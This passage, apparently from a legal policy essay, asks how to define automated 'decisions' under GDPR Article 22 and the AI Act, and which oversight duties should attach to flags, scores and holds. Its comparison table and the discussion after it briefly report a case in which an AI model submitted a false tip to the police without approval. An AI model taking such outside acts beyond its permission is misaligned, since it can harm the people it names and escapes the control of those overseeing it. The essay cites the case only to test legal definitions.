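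- Formal act: an organisation settles someone's rights, status or access, for example by refusing a claim or closing an account.
- Fully automated outcome: software produces a result with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and no person contributes meaningfully to it.
- Material influence: software affects the substance of a decision, and so its outcome, even though a person makes the decision.
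- Changed treatment: software changes what happens to a person, including by delaying a payment or exposing the person to closer scrutiny.
- Outside act: an AI agent does something that takes effect beyond its own working files, such as sending a message, submitting a form or restricting an account. The amount of oversight depends on how severe the effect is and how easily someone can reverse it.

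In the canteen cook's case, the formal act is the official's final answer about her rent help. A rule based on material influence would also cover her fraud score if the score swayed that answer. A rule based on changed treatment would apply weeks earlier, when the software sent her file to the compliance unit.

### Where scholars locate the decision

Legal scholars have written most about fully automated outcomes because Article 22 of the GDPR defines decisions that way. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the article into four conditions. A flag that leads to a human investigation perhaps clearly meets only one of them, that the processing is automated.

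Binns and Veale raise two further problems with this definition in *Is That Your Final Decision?*. An organisation can have plenty of human involvement overall and still leave some people with none. For example, doctors at the hospital that ranked patients for extra care considered many of those with middling scores, but the programme gave them no reason to consider those at the bottom. It is also unclear whether an effect must happen or only be possible. If only actual effects count, a bank can't know which customers the rule protects until its software has held their payments.

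The definition can also protect the wrong people. Under ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, software approves applicants whose data produce no match and passes the others to an official. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 covers the automated approvals even though they are favourable. It does not cover the matches that put other travellers under suspicion, because an official takes over.

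One solution is to look for the decision earlier in the process. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that a score or ranking can be a fully automated decision in its own right, followed by a separate human one. They say this doesn't make the word "solely" in Article 22 redundant, because the rule would cover only the automated step, not the human decision after it, and only if the automated step seriously affects someone. Nobody then has to judge whether the human involvement was "meaningful". The Court of Justice reached a similar result later that year in the SCHUFA ruling.

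In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Genicot points out a practical difficulty with that ruling. The same credit score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, but not when another bank weighs it with other evidence. The scoring company therefore has to know what information it owes people before it can know how a bank will use the score. American credit law avoids this problem by attaching a duty to the score itself. Credit agencies must give consumers who ask their scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. A similar duty could apply when a system flags someone.

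A system can materially influence a decision even when a human is involved. This matters because complying with one EU law may weaken the protection another provides. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, discusses the legal scholar Sarra's concern that an organisation providing the human oversight required by the AI Act may thereby take its decisions out of Article 22, so people lose the right to contest them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) relies on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that a decision can still count as automated despite such oversight if the outcome rests decisively on the software.

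A Portuguese case comes closer to an ordinary flag. A university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. Professors would use the score to choose whom to investigate. In 2021 the data protection authority rejected the university's argument that this left the decision to the professors. Mike explains that the university had given the professors no criteria for interpreting the scores, so they might have routinely confirmed the software's results.

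Palmiotto would ask what role an output plays, not just whether a decision is automated. She distinguishes automated triage and automated suspicion from "automated evidence", where officials use the output to prove a fact. Canadian authorities, for example, used a face recognition comparison as their main evidence when they took refugee status from two sisters. Classifying an output as suspicion or evidence lets a court apply existing rules that suspicion must be reasonable and that people must be able to see and challenge the evidence against them.

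Mike proposes a narrower test than changed treatment, under which an automated output is significant if it judges a person in a way that changes their standing and therefore their access to something important. Italy's data protection authority applied Article 22 to Deliveroo's ranking of couriers because the ranking determined who could get shifts at peak hours. By contrast, a driver who isn't offered one particular ride has lost little.

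This distinction works well on platforms where another ride soon comes along, but badly where a person may get only one chance. Mike treats it as harmless in this sense when software never shows someone a job advertisement, even though a similar job might not come up for a year.

### Six cases under five definitions

The table applies the definitions as general tests, whatever law governed each case.

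| Case | Formal act | Fully automated outcome | Material influence | Changed treatment | Outside act by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC's HICO tool | Only the suspension | No: staff recommend each suspension | Probably: advisors recommended more suspensions with the tool | Yes: flagged clients face a review | No: the alert goes to staff |
| HMRC's child benefit match | Only the final finding | Arguably: staff suspended payments by hand but had little else to check | Yes, if a suspension counts as a decision | Yes: payments stopped | No: staff stopped the payments |
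| Bank of America's filter | The rejected claim, but not the freeze | Yes: nobody investigated | Yes: the filter settled the result | Yes: people lost access to their money | No: the filter was not an agent |
| Care-management ranking | No: nobody refused the patient a place | Partly: the programme sent the lowest-scored patients to no doctor | Yes: the score determined whom doctors considered | Yes, if missing out counts | No: the software only ranked patients |
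| Face recognition match | Only the arrest | No: a detective acted on the match | Yes, where it supplied the only suspect | Yes, once police act on it | No: the software only returned photos |
| False police tip | No: the tip settled nothing | No: it had no known effect on anyone | No: it reached no investigator | No: nobody's treatment changed | Yes: the model submitted a form to the police |

A rule based on formal acts would apply too late in most of these cases. HMRC stopped paying child benefit before it had found anyone ineligible, so a claimant who waited for the final finding to object would already have gone without the money. A rule based on fully automated outcomes would clearly cover only Bank of America's filter.

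A definition based on material influence does much better, but it still requires a decision for the software to influence. If HMRC regards a suspension as a pause rather than a decision, it can argue that the travel match influenced no decision until the final finding. Influence is also hard to prove, as ACC's higher rate of recommended suspensions showed.

Defining a decision as a change in treatment covers the first five cases if the rule compares a person's treatment with what they would have received under a different ranking. Comparing it only with their earlier treatment would miss a patient who ranks too low, because her care stays the same as the day before.

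Only the outside-act definition covers the police tip. Limiting that definition to agents seems hard to justify, because Bank of America's filter locked people's accounts without approval, just as an agent might. Under that limit, a bank could avoid the rule by replacing its agent with three fixed conditions. Article 22 has no such gap. Mike reports that in 2019 Finland's data protection authority applied it to a lender that automatically rejected applicants because of their age.

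No single definition covers all six cases. The best combination is probably the "changed treatment" definition for outputs about people and the "outside acts" definition for any software that acts without approval, whether or not it is an AI agent. Together they cover everything in the table, but also a lot that nobody needs to oversee.

### Objections to a broad definition

A spam filter affects what happens to a message and sometimes to its sender, for example by hiding a job application. A search engine that ranks one plumber above another affects both businesses. Nannini (2025) makes a similar objection in *From Categorical to Contextual*, saying that the EU AI Act's treatment of profiling puts a music service that suggests songs in the same position as a credit score. This overstates what the Act does, since music recommendations aren't on its list of high-risk uses, but it is a good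 objection to a rule that has no list and treats every effect on a person alike.

Broad rules also cost money. Suppose a benefits agency flags 6,500 of 100,000 claims, and each written explanation takes 20 minutes of staff time. Explaining every flag would take almost 2,200 hours. Organisations that can't tell whether a rule applies may also pay for legal advice and paperwork that protect nobody. UK organisations already report uncertainty about how the rules on automated decisions apply, according to an impact assessment by ICO (2026). Only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. A definition that included every ranking and filter would cover many firms that don't think of themselves as making automated decisions.

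Fraud control could also become slower. If a bank had to warn customers before holding a payment, a thief would have time to move the money.

The hardest objection to answer is that an agency that finds the duties too expensive might switch off its software and let officials choose whom to check based on their own suspicions. An official may pick out a claimant because of her accent and record the choice as routine. Nobody could test that hunch for bias, as outsiders tested the Swedish benefit agency's model, because the official's real reason would not be recorded.

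### Thresholds for severity, reversibility and scale

A broad definition of "decision" is workable if it only determines which systems someone has to look at, and thresholds determine what the organisation must then do. Nannini proposes a similar approach for the AI Act, with a test based on how much weight the output has in a decision, whether the outcome is reversible, how transparent the system is and how much control the user has.

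Severity depends on what the person could lose. The possible loss of income, housing, medical care, liberty or access to one's own money should trigger the full set of duties, while a poor song recommendation should trigger none. In the benefits example, the agency might suspend 500 of the 6,500 flagged claims and keep paying the rest while it asks those claimants for a document. If only suspensions needed a full explanation, the work would fall from almost 2,200 hours to about 170, and the agency would have a reason to suspend fewer people.

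A measure should count as reversible only if its consequences can be undone. In 2021 a Dutch court held that Uber's temporary suspensions for suspected fraud fell outside Article 22, partly because Uber could reverse them, as Mike recounts. Five years later the Dutch regulator fined Uber partly for temporary blocks, a decision that Uber has appealed. The regulator's approach is more convincing, because lifting a block doesn't give a driver back the day's income.

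The number of people a system affects is useful for setting duties that apply to the whole system. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires every online platform to explain the main parameters of its recommendations. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Operators of systems that affect many people should have extra duties, such as regular audits, but everyone affected should have a right to a notice, however few they are, because even one mistaken arrest is serious.

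These thresholds also answer the other objections, though not completely. A bank can hold a suspicious payment and then notify the customer immediately, so the notice doesn't delay stopping the thief. If the duties apply to a suspension whether a person or software prompted it, an agency can't escape them by switching off its software. That should discourage officials from acting on undisclosed suspicions but won't end the practice, since an official can still describe a hunch as a random check.

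The thresholds are hard to apply because severity varies from person to person. The ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* notes that a ban from an online service may matter little to one user and cause another financial loss. The organisation often can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with. It could assume the worst ordinary case, for example by treating every account that receives wages as one that pays the rent, but this would bring back some of the burden that the thresholds reduce.

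Small effects can also add up even if none of them crosses a threshold alone. If the software costs a driver €4 on each of 250 working days, he loses €1,000 a year. Mike argues that Article 22 can cover such cumulative effects, and that the main obstacle is evidence. The driver would need a long record of the rides offered to him and to other drivers, and the platform holds that record.

A small group for whom most flags are wrong can go unnoticed in large totals, as claimants in Northern Ireland did in HMRC's totals. If organisations grade their own systems, they will have the same incentive to be lenient as providers who claim exemptions under the EU AI Act.

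### The case for dropping the word "decision"

Some critics think lawmakers should stop refining the definition of "decision" and instead attach oversight to uses, such as benefit fraud detection, or to harms, such as lost income. The AI Act already does much of the first through its list of high-risk uses. The American prohibition on unfair practices, which regulators enforced against Bank of America, is an example of oversight based on harm.

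European courts have sometimes assessed such systems without settling whether their outputs are "decisions". In 2020 a Dutch court considered SyRI, a government system that combined data from different agencies to find possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned, although it had no legal effect. The court left open whether the report was an automated decision. It took the report's effect into account when it assessed the SyRI legislation under the right to private life, and found that the legislation violated that right.

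The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to software that screens airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Palmiotto notes that the court examined the screening without first classifying it as fully or partly automated. The court required the criteria to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, and required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. It later added that states must give the authorities enough staff and resources for these reviews. The cases show that a court can regulate a flag directly, but they concern security, so they don't settle what a benefits agency must do.

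*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument for moving oversight away from the individual decision. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Green has since made a related point about online platforms, whose human reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

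Green's argument is strong against rules that let an organisation escape its duties by adding a reviewer. The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's first point suggests, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Approval before adoption is also limited, because an agency can change its process afterwards, as HMRC did between its child benefit pilot and full rollout. The agency would then need approval again.

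Rules based on uses cover only the uses they list, and the EU's list leaves out the handling of private health insurance claims. Rules based on harms avoid this problem but usually apply after the harm. Federal regulators, for example, penalized Bank of America almost two years after the account freezes began.

A list of uses and harms can determine which systems need testing and public justification, but not when a particular claimant's rights begin. Notice, deadlines and objections have to be tied to a specific event in her case, and an agency's use of a high-risk system is not such an event. It therefore makes sense to combine the list with a definition of "decision" based on changed treatment, which can determine when the organisation owes something to an individual.

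### Duties that could attach to a flag

A flag could create specific duties for the organisation that uses the system without having to count as a decision. These duties would matter most when the flag can lead to a suspension, a hold or an investigation.

Before suspending any payment, the organisation would tell the person what it suspects and wait for an answer. HMRC now gives child benefit claimants a month to reply. A bank that suspects theft can't wait, so it should send the notice when it places the hold, through a channel the person can still use.

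The notice has to be specific enough for the person to answer it. *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2025) explains that under the AI Act, users of high-risk systems will have to tell people that they are subject to one. That general statement would not tell the cook that the software had flagged her, or that her employer's payroll figure was the reason. Sweden's data protection authority set a better standard in 2022 when it fined the payment company Klarna. Mike reports that Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal.

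Cases where a reviewer clears someone without contacting them are harder. The Court of Justice, in its opinion on sharing passenger data with Canada, required that passengers be told about the use of their data once telling them could no longer jeopardise an investigation. ACC could similarly send clients a short message after a review that changed nothing. Some clients would worry needlessly, but others would find out that their file contained the wrong diagnosis.

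If the organisation hasn't finished its review by a fixed date, the restriction should end unless a named member of staff records a reason to extend it. The organisation would then bear the consequences of its own backlog. Staff might use the same standard sentence to extend every case, so someone would have to monitor how often they did so. If lifting the restriction automatically could reward a thief, the case should go to a senior official at the deadline instead.

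The organisation would keep a hidden-score control sample by regularly repeating the comparison of cases that reviewers see with and without the flag, including some cases chosen at random. It should hide the score but show the facts behind it, because a reviewer can't check a mismatch in earnings without seeing both figures.

Small offices would have too few flagged cases in a year to learn much from this, so they would have to pool results with others or wait longer. The method also doesn't suit face recognition, where the matching photo is the output. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest does more good there.

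For each flag, the organisation should record the output, the software version, the threshold, what the reviewer opened and for how long, and the result. It should keep a similar record when an official selects someone without software, because this is the best available protection against officials acting on suspicions they never record.

The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, according to Yusifli. That may be too short, since some of HMRC's child benefit cases were still open after almost nine months. An organisation should keep the log until the person can no longer challenge the result. But a long record of suspicion can also do harm, so once a reviewer clears someone, the organisation should remove the flag from the working file and keep it only in a log that auditors can open.

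The person should be able to correct the facts behind a flag before anyone makes a formal decision, ideally while payments continue. To do that, she needs an explanation. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the Court of Justice requires one that is complete enough, and specific enough to the person's situation, for her to verify whether an automated decision was accurate. In the passenger cases, the court also said that people must understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. The cook would need to see the payroll figure and, if the score also counted against her, the factors that raised it.

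Whoever hears the objection must be able to clear the flag and correct the record that caused it. Otherwise the same payroll error could get the cook flagged again next month.

A right to contest does little for someone who ranks too low on a list she has never heard of. A single patient's file would not have revealed the error in the hospital's ranking. The organisation therefore has to check its rankings for errors, by looking at how ill the people just below the cutoff are and whether some groups have to be sicker than others to get a place.
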